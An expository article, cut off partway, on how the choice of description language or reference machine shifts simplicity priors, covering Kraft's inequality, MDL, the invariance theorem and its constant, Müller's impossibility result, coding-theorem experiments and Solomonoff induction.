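# How the choice of description language shapes simplicity priors

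## What a simplicity prior is and why it needs a language

A simplicity prior assigns probabilities to theories before any evidence comes in, giving more probability to theories with shorter descriptions. It is a numerical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the facts equally well. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers of science all use versions of it. They all depend on a choice of language, because a description has to be in some language, and a theory that is short in one can be long in another. Changing the language changes the prior and can change which theory is favored.

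Philosophers distinguish syntactic simplicity, the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, from ontological simplicity, the number of kinds of entities the theory postulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* covers both. A simplicity prior measures something close to syntactic simplicity, in bits.

The philosopher Mario Bunge objected in 1963 that a theory's complexity depends entirely on the language that encodes it, and that this seems an indefensible basis for accepting or rejecting the theory (summarised in Webb 1996, *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*). Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, make the same point about machine learning. One can always exchange an encoding that makes a hypothesis short for one that makes it long, so there is no encoding-independent fact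 about which models are simple. Counting parameters doesn't help, since choosing parameters is itself choosing an encoding. Their example is the family of curves sin(αx), which is very flexible despite having only one parameter. Tuning α can make the curve positive or negative in any pattern at any number of suitably placed points.

How much damage this does depends on the sizes involved, and a little probability theory is enough to work them out.

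### Priors, codes and bits

Bayes's rule says how evidence should change the probability of a theory. The *prior*, P(T), is the probability of theory T before the data. The *likelihood*, P(D | T), is the probability that T gives to the data D. The *posterior*, P(T | D), is the probability of T once the data are in:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D)

A theory that makes predictions usually supplies the likelihood, because it assigns probabilities to possible observations, but it doesn't supply the prior. Vitányi and Li (2008) point out in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* that we generally don't know the prior probabilities, and that description-length methods in effect replace the unknown prior with one that depends on how we encode the hypotheses.

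A *description language* is an encoding that assigns each theory one or more code strings of 0s and 1s. The *description length* of a theory, L(T), is the number of bits in its shortest code string. Programming languages are the most versatile example of description languages. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald considers a sequence of 10,000 bits that consists of 0001 repeated 2,500 times. A one-line program in a Pascal-like language can print it. The shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses will almost certainly contain the whole sequence.

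To turn lengths into probabilities, we need a *prefix code*, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. In Grünwald's example, the items a, b and c have the codewords 0, 10 and 11. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, this would no longer be a prefix code, because 0 begins 01. Sequences of codewords could also be ambiguous, since 010 could be a followed by b, or c followed by a.

Kraft's inequality connects prefix codes with probability: a prefix code with codeword lengths L₁, L₂, … exists if and only if the sum of 2^(−Lᵢ) is at most 1. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a proof that treats each codeword as the start of a binary fraction, so that it occupies a stretch of the line from 0 to 1. The codeword 0 occupies the lower half, 10 the third quarter and 11 the last quarter. No codeword in a prefix code begins another, so the stretches don't overlap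 and their total length can't exceed 1.

The simplicity prior gives each theory the weight of its stretch of line:

P(T) = 2^(−L(T))

Each extra bit of description halves a theory's probability. If the weights add up to less than 1, we can multiply them all by the same factor to make them add up to 1, which keeps the ratios between theories the same.

Conversely, for any prior probabilities P(T), there is a prefix code that gives each theory T a length of −log₂ P(T), rounded up to a whole number. In the language defined by that code, those probabilities are a simplicity prior to within a bit or so. Someone who thinks the most complicated theory is the most likely can write down a language in which it is the shortest. Preferring shorter theories therefore rules out almost nothing until someone fixes the language.

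### Log-odds in bits

For two rival theories, write Bayes's rule once for each and divide. P(D) cancels. Taking base-2 logarithms turns the products into sums, and since the logarithm of 2^(−L(T)) is −L(T), the result is

log₂ [P(T₁ | D) / P(T₂ | D)] = [L(T₂) − L(T₁)] + log₂ [P(D | T₁) / P(D | T₂)]

The left side is the posterior *log-odds in bits* for theory 1 over theory 2. Zero means even odds, one bit means 2 to 1, and ten bits mean 1,024 to 1. The first term on the right is theory 1's prior advantage, the number of bits by which its description is shorter. It is the only term that depends on the language. The second term is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better theory 1 predicted the data.

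Suppose that theory 1 takes 40 bits to describe in language A and theory 2 takes 52. The prior then favors theory 1 by 12 bits, or odds of 4,096 to 1. In language B, the same theories take 55 and 49 bits, so the prior favors theory 2 by 6 bits, or 64 to 1. Switching from A to B changes the odds by 18 bits, a factor of 262,144, even though the theories' predictions stay the same.

Suppose each new observation favours theory 2 by half a bit, meaning that theory 2 gave it about 1.41 times the probability that theory 1 did. Someone who uses language A needs 24 observations to reach even odds, while someone who uses language B already thought theory 2 more probable before the first observation. If these are the only two theories, the probability of theory 2 changes as follows.

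| Observations | Log-odds for theory 2, language A | Probability, A | Log-odds for theory 2, language B | Probability, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 bits | 0.02% | +6 bits | 98.5% |
| 12 | −6 bits | 1.5% | +12 bits | 99.98% |
| 24 | 0 bits | 50% | +18 bits | 99.9996% |
| 48 | +12 bits | 99.98% | +30 bits | 99.9999999% |

The two log-odds columns differ by 18 bits in every row, and no amount of data will narrow that gap. The gap between the probabilities does shrink, because 12 bits and 30 bits both amount to near-certainty, and in this sense data can "remove" a shift. At half a bit per observation, the user of language A needs 36 more observations than the user of B to reach the same log-odds. The delay would be 1,800 observations if each one carried only a hundredth of a bit.

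Until the data favor one theory over another, the choice between them depends only on the description language. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The rule to learn accepts a string if it is a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. The training data are all the strings of up to four symbols, each with the right answer. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a rule that merely lists those two strings also gets every training example right. The log-likelihood ratio between the two rules is therefore zero, and the simplicity prior favors whichever has the shorter description. That can easily be the list, which fails on 000111. In a language with a primitive (an operation supplied without definition) for comparing the lengths of blocks, the general rule could be shorter. In either language, a single reliable example of 000111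 marked as accepted would refute the list. But some pairs of theories agree on every possible observation, so no example can separate them.

### Why no language is neutral

Every language gives some theories shorter descriptions at the expense of others, because there are only so many short descriptions. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−length) over all theories is at most 1, where length is the number of bits in a theory's description. A theory of length k or less adds at least 2^(−k) to that sum, so at most 2^k theories can have length k or less. No language can describe more than 1,024 theories in ten bits or fewer, or more than about a million in twenty.

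In the three-word code, the weights ½, ¼ and ¼ already add up to the limit of 1, so c can have a one-bit codeword only if the codeword for a gets longer.

A language can partly avoid favouring some theories over others if it only has to cover a finite list. It can treat M theories alike by assigning each of them log₂ M bits, rounded up if necessary. But Yang and colleagues note that any theory off the list then has infinite length and zero prior probability, so the choice of list still favours some theories. With infinitely many theories, equal treatment is impossible, because only finitely many can be shorter than any given length and the rest must trail off towards zero probability.

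Short codewords are scarce, which is also why the language has to be chosen before seeing the data. Grünwald notes that a code fixed in advance has less than one chance in a million of compressing a run of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits. After the tosses, anyone can design a code that gives the observed run the codeword 1, and choosing the language after seeing the data can likewise make any theory look simple.

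The philosopher John Norton thinks a simplicity prior needs a case for its language as well as a case for simplicity. In a passage that *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) quotes, he holds that descriptive complexity is a good guide to truth only when someone has picked a language in which the true claims are simple. On this view, the guidance comes from background knowledge about the subject, and calling a claim "simple" is an indirect way of reporting that knowledge.

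Grünwald's answer is that preferring short descriptions is a strategy for learning from small samples. Strategies aren't true or false, so using this one doesn't commit anyone to the claim that the world is simple. Grünwald also notes that, with any code for the hypotheses that stays the same at every sample size, picking the shortest total description will eventually settle on the true hypothesis for a wide variety of models, provided that hypothesis has a finite length in the code. A poor choice of language therefore need not mislead forever, but it can still mislead someone with fifty data points, because the sample size at which the method settles depends on both the code and the truth. Grünwald concedes that different codes lead to different preferences, and that this result gives no guidance on choosing a code that works well on small samples.

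Yang and colleagues prove a standard guarantee that shows how many more examples a learner needs when its language makes the true rule longer. Suppose the examples are noise-free and drawn independently from one source. Then, with 95% confidence, the shortest rule that fits n examples has an error rate of at most (L ln 2 + ln 20)/n, where L is the length of the true rule in bits. Guaranteeing an error rate of 1% or less takes about 3,070 examples if the true rule is 40 bits long and about 4,110 if it is 55 bits long, a tolerable increase of about a third. But the guarantee covers only new cases from the same source. Two languages can lead to different rules that both meet the guarantee but disagree on cases from other sources.

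### Selecting one theory or keeping them all

The method of picking the shortest total description is called *minimum description length*, or MDL. Jorma Rissanen developed it from 1978 onwards, and Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a close relative, minimum message length, in 1968. In its basic two-part form, MDL selects the theory that minimises

L(T) + L(D | T)

where L(D | T) is the number of bits needed to encode the data with the theory's help, equal to −log₂ P(D | T). A theory that predicts the data well leaves little to encode. A polynomial that passes through every point on a graph has a tiny second term and a large first term, because its many coefficients take bits to write down; a straight line has the reverse. Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes's rule gives the same sum plus a constant, so two-part MDL picks out the theory with the highest posterior probability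 under the simplicity prior. Later, "refined" versions of MDL replace the two-part code with one built from a whole family of hypotheses, partly to escape the arbitrary choice of L(T).

MDL keeps only the best theory, whereas a Bayesian who keeps the whole posterior averages the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their probabilities. Vitányi and Li show the difference with a coin whose probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3. Suppose the evidence so far gives the 1/3 hypothesis a probability of 2/3 and the 2/3 hypothesis a probability of 1/3. Using only the more probable hypothesis, the predicted probability of heads is 1/3, while the weighted average is 4/9.

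Selecting one hypothesis and averaging over them also respond differently to a change of language. The odds between the two coin hypotheses are 2 to 1, a lead of one bit. If a new language shifts the odds by two bits the other way, they become 1 to 2. Selection then switches to the other hypothesis and its prediction changes from 1/3 to 2/3, while the averaged prediction changes only from 4/9 to 5/9. Under selection, a change of language has no effect on the prediction if the leading hypothesis stays ahead, but a small change can reverse the choice if the lead is small. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) suggests that automated research systems use both approaches, combining models for prediction and using minimum message length to find compact laws that people can inspect and test.

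The same three questions arise for any simplicity prior. The first is what serves as its language. This may be a programming language, a set of predicates or a set of mathematical operators, and sometimes nobody chose it deliberately. The second is how many bits a change of language can shift between rival theories. For general-purpose computer languages, a result called the invariance theorem limits the shift, though the limit may be large. The third is whether more data removes the shift, and whether it does so quickly enough to help in practice.

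## Kolmogorov complexity: the invariance theorem and the size of its constant

A program that prints a string describes it, and the length of the shortest such program is the string's *Kolmogorov complexity*. Theories can be measured this way too, because a program can calculate a theory's predictions. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s.

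In Kolmogorov complexity, the description language is the computer that runs the programs. Solomonoff and Kolmogorov each proved that switching between any two suitable computers never changes a string's complexity by more than a fixed number of bits. People often cite this *invariance theorem* as a reason not to worry about the choice of language. But the theorem doesn't give the size of that number, and the larger it is, the more the choice can matter.

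### The theorem and its proof

A *machine* U is a computable rule that takes a string of 0s and 1s, the program, and either outputs a string or never finishes. The complexity of a string x relative to U is

C_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

where |p| is the length of program p in bits. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, point out that U could equally be an interpreter for a programming language or a decompressor for compressed files.

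A machine that only copies its input to its output makes a poor language, because it gives every string a complexity equal to the string's length. Solomonoff therefore required U to be *universal*, meaning that for every machine V there is a fixed string v such that U(vp) = V(p) for every program p. Putting v, which Solomonoff called the "translation instructions", in front of a program written for V makes the program run on U.

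The invariance theorem follows in three steps.

1. Let p be the shortest program for x on V, so that |p| = C_V(x).
2. Give U the string vp. Since U(vp) = V(p) = x, this string is a program for x on U, and its length is |v| + C_V(x).
3. The shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that, so C_U(x) ≤ C_V(x) + |v|.

The prefix v depends on the two machines but not on x, so the same bound holds for every string. If V is universal too, it has a prefix u for running U's programs, and the same argument gives C_V(x) ≤ C_U(x) + |u|. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than the length of the longer prefix.

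The fixed prefix is essential to the proof. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes a machine that runs program q only when its input is q written twice. It can compute everything an ordinary universal machine can, but it doubles every description length, so the difference in description length between the two machines grows without limit.

A simplicity prior requires the programs to form a prefix code. The corresponding measure, *prefix complexity* or K, is slightly larger than C, and the same proof works for it.

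No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can check the size of the gap by computing both complexities for every string. A search through programs gives an upper bound that eventually falls to the true value, but Vitányi shows that there is no general way to tell when it has done so. People can, however, measure the length of a translation prefix that someone has written.

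### What the theorem leaves open

Switching from one universal machine to another can reverse which of two theories is simpler. Say U needs a 20-bit prefix to run V's programs, and V needs a 30-bit prefix to run U's. If theory 1 takes 100 bits on U and theory 2 takes 110, the theorem allows them to take 125 and 95 bits on V. The log-odds would move from 10 bits in favor of theory 1 to 30 bits in favor of theory 2, a shift of 40 bits. The largest shift the theorem allows is 50 bits, the sum of the two prefixes, because one theory can get longer while the other gets shorter.

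The invariance theorem's constant can matter to a simplicity prior however long the strings are, because the prior depends on differences between description lengths. A 400-bit difference multiplies the odds by 2^400, whatever the two lengths are. Zenil, Badillo and colleagues (2017), in *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution*, make the usual claim that the choice of machine can safely be ignored in the long term, though they add that the theorem gives no rate of convergence. The constant does become negligible as a proportion of complexity, since a 400-bit disagreement over a string with a complexity of a million bits is 0.04%.

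Bauwens and colleagues give an application in which the difference between machines decides the outcome. Someone produces 1,000 bits and says that they came from tossing a fair coin. Every sequence has the same probability, 2^(−1000), yet a thousand zeros would make anyone suspicious because that sequence has a short description. They propose measuring the evidence against the coin by multiplying the sequence's probability by 2^C, where C is its complexity, since about 2^C sequences are at least as simple. Suppose a sequence has a complexity of 950 bits on one machine and 1,000 bits on another, a difference of only 5% of its length. It scores 2^(−50) on the first machine, which is overwhelming evidence against a fair coin, and 1 on the second, which is no evidence at all.

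### A machine with one cheap codeword

Nothing in the theorem stops the constant from being enormous, as a simple construction shows. Choose any string s and any universal machine U, and build a new machine W with two rules:

- on input 1, output s;
- on input 0 followed by y, run U on y.

W is universal because it can run any program for U once a 0 is added in front. The string s has a complexity of one bit on W, and the complexity of every other string is at most one bit higher than on U.

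Müller, in *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible*, uses this construction, with the 0 and 1 swapped, on a string s of a million coin tosses. Given random input, an ordinary machine U outputs s with probability about 2^(−1,000,000), while the altered machine W outputs it with probability more than one half. The invariance theorem holds for this pair of machines, but W needs only a one-bit prefix to imitate U, while U needs a prefix of roughly a million bits to imitate W, because that prefix has to include s.

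A simplicity prior can favor one theory even more cheaply. Suppose a theory used to need 500 bits. Reserve a 10-bit codeword for it, and multiply the prior probability of every other theory by 1 − 2^(−10), or 1,023/1,024, to make room. Each of the others loses

−log₂(1 − 2^(−10)) ≈ 0.0014 bits

The favored theory gains 490 bits, which multiplies its odds against every rival by about 3 × 10^147. The odds between any two rivals stay the same, so someone who never considers the favored theory could not notice the change.

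Machine W added a whole bit to the descriptions of the other strings because a one-bit codeword uses up half of the available probability. A 10-bit codeword uses less than a thousandth, so even a hundred theories with 10-bit codewords would add only about 0.15 bits to each of the other descriptions. Kraft's inequality limits the number of short codewords, but it leaves more than enough to favor a handful of theories. Evidence can still overcome the 490-bit advantage, which 980 observations would cancel if each favored a rival by half a bit.

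Mathematicians can also choose the machine for legitimate reasons. Bauwens and colleagues prove that one can design a machine to keep the constants small in a particular set of theorems. They reserve 10-bit codewords for operations such as swapping the two members of a pair, so applying any of these operations adds at most ten bits to a description. They suggest that a hundred such operations would fit.

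### Estimates for ordinary machines

Machine W is contrived, and the constants between languages people would actually choose might be much smaller. Bauwens and colleagues collect the estimates mathematicians have offered since 1965.

Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine without some arbitrariness, but he expected the complexities from "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. On that estimate, the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes.

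In 1977 Leonid Levin noted that complexity often appears in the exponent of important formulas, as in the coin example, and that in those cases only a constant of some tens of bits is acceptable in practice. To get a smaller constant, he designed a specific language, and he thought its constants relative to other natural choices would not exceed a few hundred bits, or perhaps several tens in one version. Getting down to a few bits would require a very explicit idea of what "natural" means. As far as Bauwens and colleagues can tell, nobody has used Levin's language since.

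John Tromp computed actual numbers. Tromp used combinatory logic, a minimal programming language in which every program consists of a few basic functions applied to one another. Its universal combinator, a program that can run all the others, takes 425 bits. Tromp also proved, for a machine based on this language, that

K(x, y) ≤ K(x) + K(y | x*) + 1876

where x* is the shortest program for x. In words, a program for the pair x and y need be at most 1,876 bits longer than the shortest program for x plus the shortest program that produces y when given x*. Neither figure is a translation constant between rival languages, but they show what basic operations cost in a language built for brevity.

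The highest estimate of the constant comes from the size of real interpreters and compilers. A translation prefix is an interpreter for one language written in another. On early computers with 32 kilobytes of memory, an interpreter or compiler for a language like Pascal could sometimes fit into several kilobytes. Bauwens and colleagues take this to suggest constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, though they call the analogy rough.

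The table converts these figures into odds, using 30 bits for Levin's "tens" and 300 for Kolmogorov's "hundreds". The last column shows how many observations would cancel a shift of that size if each carried half a bit of evidence.

| Basis | Bits | Factor by which the odds change | Observations to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin's acceptable size | 30 | 10^9 | 60 |
| Kolmogorov's expectation | 300 | 2 × 10^90 | 600 |
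| Tromp's universal combinator | 425 | 9 × 10^127 | 850 |
| Tromp's constant for pairs | 1,876 | 5 × 10^564 | 3,752 |
| Interpreter analogy, low end | 10,000 | 10^3,010 | 20,000 |
| Interpreter analogy, high end | 100,000 | 10^30,103 | 200,000 |

Most people would not want an arbitrary choice to cause a shift of even 30 bits, though enough informative data could overcome the largest of these shifts.

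The constants are also only upper bounds, so the shift in the odds between two particular theories may be far smaller. Suppose that the shortest program for either theory on U is the interpreter for V followed by the theory's shortest program for V. Both programs are then exactly |v| bits longer on U than on V, and the odds between the theories don't change. The odds shift only when U has a shortcut for one theory that it lacks for the other, as W has for s. So when the interpreter is 10,000 bits long, the theorem allows two programming languages to disagree by 10,000 bits about a pair of theories that a scientist would care about, but it doesn't show that they do.

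### Machines that emulate one another

The construction of W suggests a way to tell natural machines from contrived ones. U is easy to imitate on W, but W is very hard to imitate on U, so perhaps contrived machines are in general the ones that are hard to imitate. Müller turned this idea into a random process.

After a universal machine reads one bit of input, it acts as a new machine on the rest. For example, W behaves exactly like U after reading a 0. At least one of the two possible bits always leaves a machine that is also universal. Müller's process moves from machine to machine in this way, tossing a coin whenever both bits lead to universal machines. It moves directly from W to U, but to get from U to W it would have to select, by chance, the long prefix that contains s.

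If the process settled down, it would spend a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run. Those shares would form a natural probability distribution over machines, with very little probability on contrived ones like W. Averaging over machines, using these probabilities as weights, would give each string a probability that doesn't depend on any particular machine.

Müller proved that the process never settles down. The proof uses an infinite chain of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it hands over to an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the chain. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and keeps halving. The chance of never leaving it is therefore

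(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.29

A process that starts at M₁ has at least a 29% chance of never returning. Since the process can get from any universal machine to any other, it eventually leaves each one for good, and the long-run share of every machine is zero.

The process does settle down for some smaller sets of machines that exclude such chains, but Müller's second argument shows why restricting the set doesn't help. Any computable renaming of strings that gives each string a new name, with no two sharing one, can be applied to the output of every machine. If one machine could simulate another before the renaming, it can still do so afterwards with the same prefix, so the process works identically on the original set and the renamed copy. If the original set gives a settled distribution, so does the copy, and the process provides no basis for choosing between them. Yet the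 strings that are simple under one can be completely different from those that are simple under the other. For example, a renaming that swaps a million random bits with the string 0 gives the random bits a very short program.

Müller's physical example is a box of gas. Measuring the complexity of the gas's state requires writing the state as a string, perhaps listing the particles' positions before their velocities, or the reverse. Switching between two such formats is a renaming. Müller concludes from this that every attempt to remove the machine-dependence must fail.

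The theorems cover only the emulation process, and the wider conclusion is an argument by analogy. The argument is strong against any method based only on how machines emulate one another, because renaming the machines leaves those relations unchanged. A method that uses other information, such as how big a machine is or whether anyone could build it, can distinguish a machine from its renamed copy, but the use of that information then needs to be justified.

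### The smallest machine and the physical universe

The obvious criterion for choosing a universal machine is its size. The new language shortens the description of the favored theory by 490 bits, but those bits move into the specification of the language, which has to spell the theory out. Choosing the smallest universal machine would therefore exclude W whenever s is long and random.

The size of a reference machine depends on how it is described. One person might count the entries in a machine's rule table, while another might count the bits in a combinator that imitates it, and the two could pick different machines as the simplest. Goertzel (2020), in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, calls this a regress, because choosing the simplest reference machine means choosing the simplest measure of simplicity, which needs a measure of its own. Goertzel adds that anyone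 who picks the machine by some other principle should say so, because that principle is at least as important as Occam's razor in deciding between hypotheses.

Size is still useful despite the regress. If two machines can each imitate the other with a 400-bit prefix, the odds between any two theories can shift by at most 800 bits. This limit excludes million-bit contrivances but still allows far more variation than Levin wanted.

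*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (Özkural, 2015) tries to stop the regress by taking the physical universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message becomes the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it. A device of volume V gets a prior weight proportional to e^(−λV), where λ sets how quickly the weight falls as volume increases. The definition uses no programming language, so Özkural expects many of the arbitrary constants to disappear.

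Several choices remain, including the value of λ. Özkural calls λ = 1 the unbiased choice but allows that there may be physical reasons for a smaller value. Özkural also favors measuring volume in Planck units, the natural units of fundamental physics. A cubic nanometer contains more than 10^77 Planck volumes, so with λ = 1 a device one cubic nanometer larger than another would incur an extra penalty of more than 10^77 bits. Halving λ halves every such difference. Özkural also proposes six alternatives to volume, based on the energy or action (energy multiplied by time) needed to run the device, to build it, or both, without showing that they would rank messages in the same order. Someone also has to decide which physical signals stand for which letters. In Özkural's example, the frequency of a photon stands for a letter, and changing that assignment is a renaming in Müller's sense.

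Özkural admits other drawbacks. The universe is the lowest-level computer possible, physicists can't yet fully describe how it computes, and problems at everyday scales would be infeasible without a memory bank of prior information. Solomonoff had also found an objective machine and dismissed it because it contained no prior information. Goertzel's regress also applies here, because if scientists choose their physics partly for its simplicity, they can't use that physics to define simplicity.

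### Counting the outputs of small machines

A more practical approach is to run huge numbers of tiny machines and count what they print. It relies on Levin's *coding theorem*. Let m(x) be the probability that a universal machine outputs x when its program comes from coin tosses. The theorem states that

K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + a constant

Strings that come up often are therefore simple, and counting outputs can replace the search for the shortest program. In *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences*, Delahaye and Zenil (2007) applied this method to short strings, where the choice of machine matters most. They ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and samples of larger ones. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. They also ran cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update at once according to the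 values of their neighbors. Among four-bit strings, 0000 and 1111 ranked as the simplest on both kinds of machine, followed by 0101 and 1010. Delahaye and Zenil conjectured that, as the samples grow, all such systems will converge on a single distribution, which would define the complexity of short strings without an arbitrary constant.

In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) extended the count to Turing machines with five states, of which there are about 27 trillion. They used symmetries to avoid running most of them and stopped the rest after 500 steps. The computation took 18 days on 25 processors and produced 99,608 different strings. The string 0 made up 17.5% of the outputs, which gives it a complexity of 2.5 bits. The string 0000 had a complexity of 7.9 bits, and 0001 had 8.2.

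To test how stable these values are, Soler-Toscano and colleagues compared them with values from four-state machines, which produce only 1,832 strings. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. The two values for a string differed by at most 5 bits, and by at most 2.8 bits among the most frequent quarter of strings. Some pairs of strings, including 000100 and 101001, changed places. Soler-Toscano and colleagues treat the 5 bits as an estimate of the constant in the invariance theorem, which would make the constant remarkably small. But both sets contain the same type of machine, and every four-state machine also appears among the five-state ones, so the comparison measures the small effect of adding a state, not the effect of changing the type of machine.

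Zenil and Delahaye (2009), in *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, had made that comparison. They sampled 2,000 each of Turing machines, cellular automata and tag systems. A tag system repeatedly deletes symbols from the front of a string and adds others to the end. For each type of machine, they ranked all strings of a given length by how often that type produced them. The rankings correlated as follows.

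| String length | Turing machines and cellular automata | Turing machines and tag systems | Cellular automata and tag systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 6 bits | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 7 bits | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 |

The agreement here is weak at best and mostly absent, which fits poorly with later accounts. Soler-Toscano and colleagues describe an important agreement with cellular automata and tag systems, and they quote Chaitin's remark that most reasonable formalisms give consistent measures for short sequences.

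The low figures may exaggerate the disagreement. The samples were small, and many strings had almost equal frequencies, so chance could easily have changed their order. In the cellular automata's ranking of four-bit strings, 1111 and 0000 each had about a third of the total, while the other fourteen each had between 1.6% and 3.3%. But the frequencies also differ. Cellular automata favored 1111 over 1110 by about 4.4 bits, whereas the five-state Turing machines favored it by about 0.3, a difference of about 4 bits, or a factor of 17 in the odds. Part of that gap may come from the method of counting, since the earlier experiment counted four-bit stretches within longer outputs and the later one counted whole outputs.

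Other comparisons suggest that the choice of machine matters less. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) reports stable complexity values when Turing machines move on a grid instead of a tape. Zenil and colleagues found that the rankings from several weaker kinds of machine correlate with those from Turing machines, and that the universal distribution could account for up to 60% of the bias towards simple strings even in the weakest kind.

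Vitányi objects to the method itself. The coding theorem has its own constant, and the standard proof makes it much larger than 100 bits, because the constant has to include the description of a machine that decodes a complicated code. The experiments concern complexities of perhaps 20 bits or less, so the constant is likely to swamp them. Vitányi also finds an error in one version of the method, where the supposed probabilities sum to infinity. The review concludes that the approach is suggestive but that nobody can prove it correct as it stands.

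Researchers still use the method. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) applies it to neural networks, with an extension that splits a large object into blocks and adds up their estimated complexities. Despite the objection, the frequencies can still serve as a description language, since any set of probabilities defines one. Adopting them means choosing five-state Turing machines with a particular table format and a 500-step limit, and the comparison with cellular automata suggests that another choice could rank the same strings quite differently.

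## Solomonoff induction: how the reference machine changes predictions

Ray Solomonoff arrived at algorithmic complexity while looking for a general method of prediction, which he published in 1964. Solomonoff induction predicts how a sequence will continue by considering every program that could have produced the data so far and giving shorter programs more weight. It requires no knowledge of the subject, since almost any data can be written as a string of bits. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that it solves the problem of how to reason from observed cases to unobserved ones. But the programs have to run on some reference machine, and the choice of machine can change the prediction.

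### The prior and its predictions

Imagine feeding coin tosses into a universal machine U and watching what it prints. U has to be *monotone*, which means that it reads its input and writes its output one bit at a time and can't erase anything it has written. The Solomonoff prior of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x:

M_U(x) = sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that make U print x, possibly followed by more

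The sum includes a program only if no shorter beginning of it already makes U print x. Otherwise it would count the same coin tosses twice.

The probability that the next bit is 1 is then

M_U(x1) / M_U(x)

where x1 is the string x followed by a 1. Programs that contradict the data drop out, and the rest keep their weights. Suppose three programs remain, a 10-bit one that continues with 1 and two 12-bit ones that continue with 0. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1, so the probability of a 1 is two thirds. This is the averaging kind of simplicity prior, in which having more programs helps a prediction as well as having shorter ones.

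Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M_U(x0) and M_U(x1) add up to less than M_U(x). A function that loses probability in this way is called a *semimeasure*. Solomonoff proposed rescaling the two values at each step so that the predicted probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that the rescaled version predicts just as well.

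### A limit on the total error

The main argument for Solomonoff induction is that there is a limit to how badly it can do. The *log loss* of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that came next, so the loss is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2, and two bits for 1/4. Suppose a program of L bits prints the true sequence on U.

1. After any number of observations, that program still agrees with the data, so it alone contributes at least 2^(−L) to M_U(x).
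2. Each prediction is a ratio of one value of M_U to the value before it. When we multiply the predictions for all the bits so far, everything cancels except M_U(x).
3. The total log loss is therefore −log₂ M_U(x), which is at most L.

Each prediction that assigns the actual outcome a probability of one half or less adds at least one bit to the total log loss. That total never exceeds L bits, so there can be at most L such predictions, however long the sequence is.

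If we switch to a machine V that needs a translation prefix of c bits to run U's programs, the same sequence has a program of L + c bits on V, so the limit rises by at most c. The table shows how many poor predictions each limit allows when L = 50 and c = 1,000, a value within the range of estimates for ordinary machines.

| Probability given to the true bit | Minimum cost of each such prediction | Most that can occur on U (50 bits) | Most that can occur on V (1,050 bits) |
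|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 1 bit | 50 | 1,050 |
| 90% or less | 0.152 bits | about 330 | about 6,900 |
| 99% or less | 0.0145 bits | about 3,400 | about 72,400 |

For a computer reading millions of bits per second, an extra thousand mistakes hardly matter. Someone who gets one observation a day could spend almost three years making them. The limit also doesn't determine when the mistakes will come, so a long run of good predictions doesn't guarantee that they are over.

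Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives a more general limit that holds even if the data don't come from a program. It treats the method as a weighted average of rival predictors. On every sequence, the average's total loss exceeds that of any one predictor in the pool by at most −log₂ of that predictor's weight. The same reasoning applies to a change of machine. Since every program for U runs on V with 1,000 extra bits, M_V(x) is at least 2^(−1,000) times M_U(x) for every string x, so V's total loss never exceeds U's by more than 1,000 bits. Rathmanner and Hutter give a similar result for random sources, such as a biased coin. The expected squared errors, summed over all predictions, are at most about 0.69 times the source's complexity in bits, plus a constant.

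### What comes after ten zeros

A limit on total loss barely constrains any single prediction. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) considers a string of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones needs a counter and takes six. On a machine with instructions similar to Python's, the first program gets more weight, and the next bit is probably a zero. But on a universal machine that Neth calls "gruesome", the second program is shorter, and the next bit is probably a one. The name comes from Nelson Goodman's artificial color word "grue".

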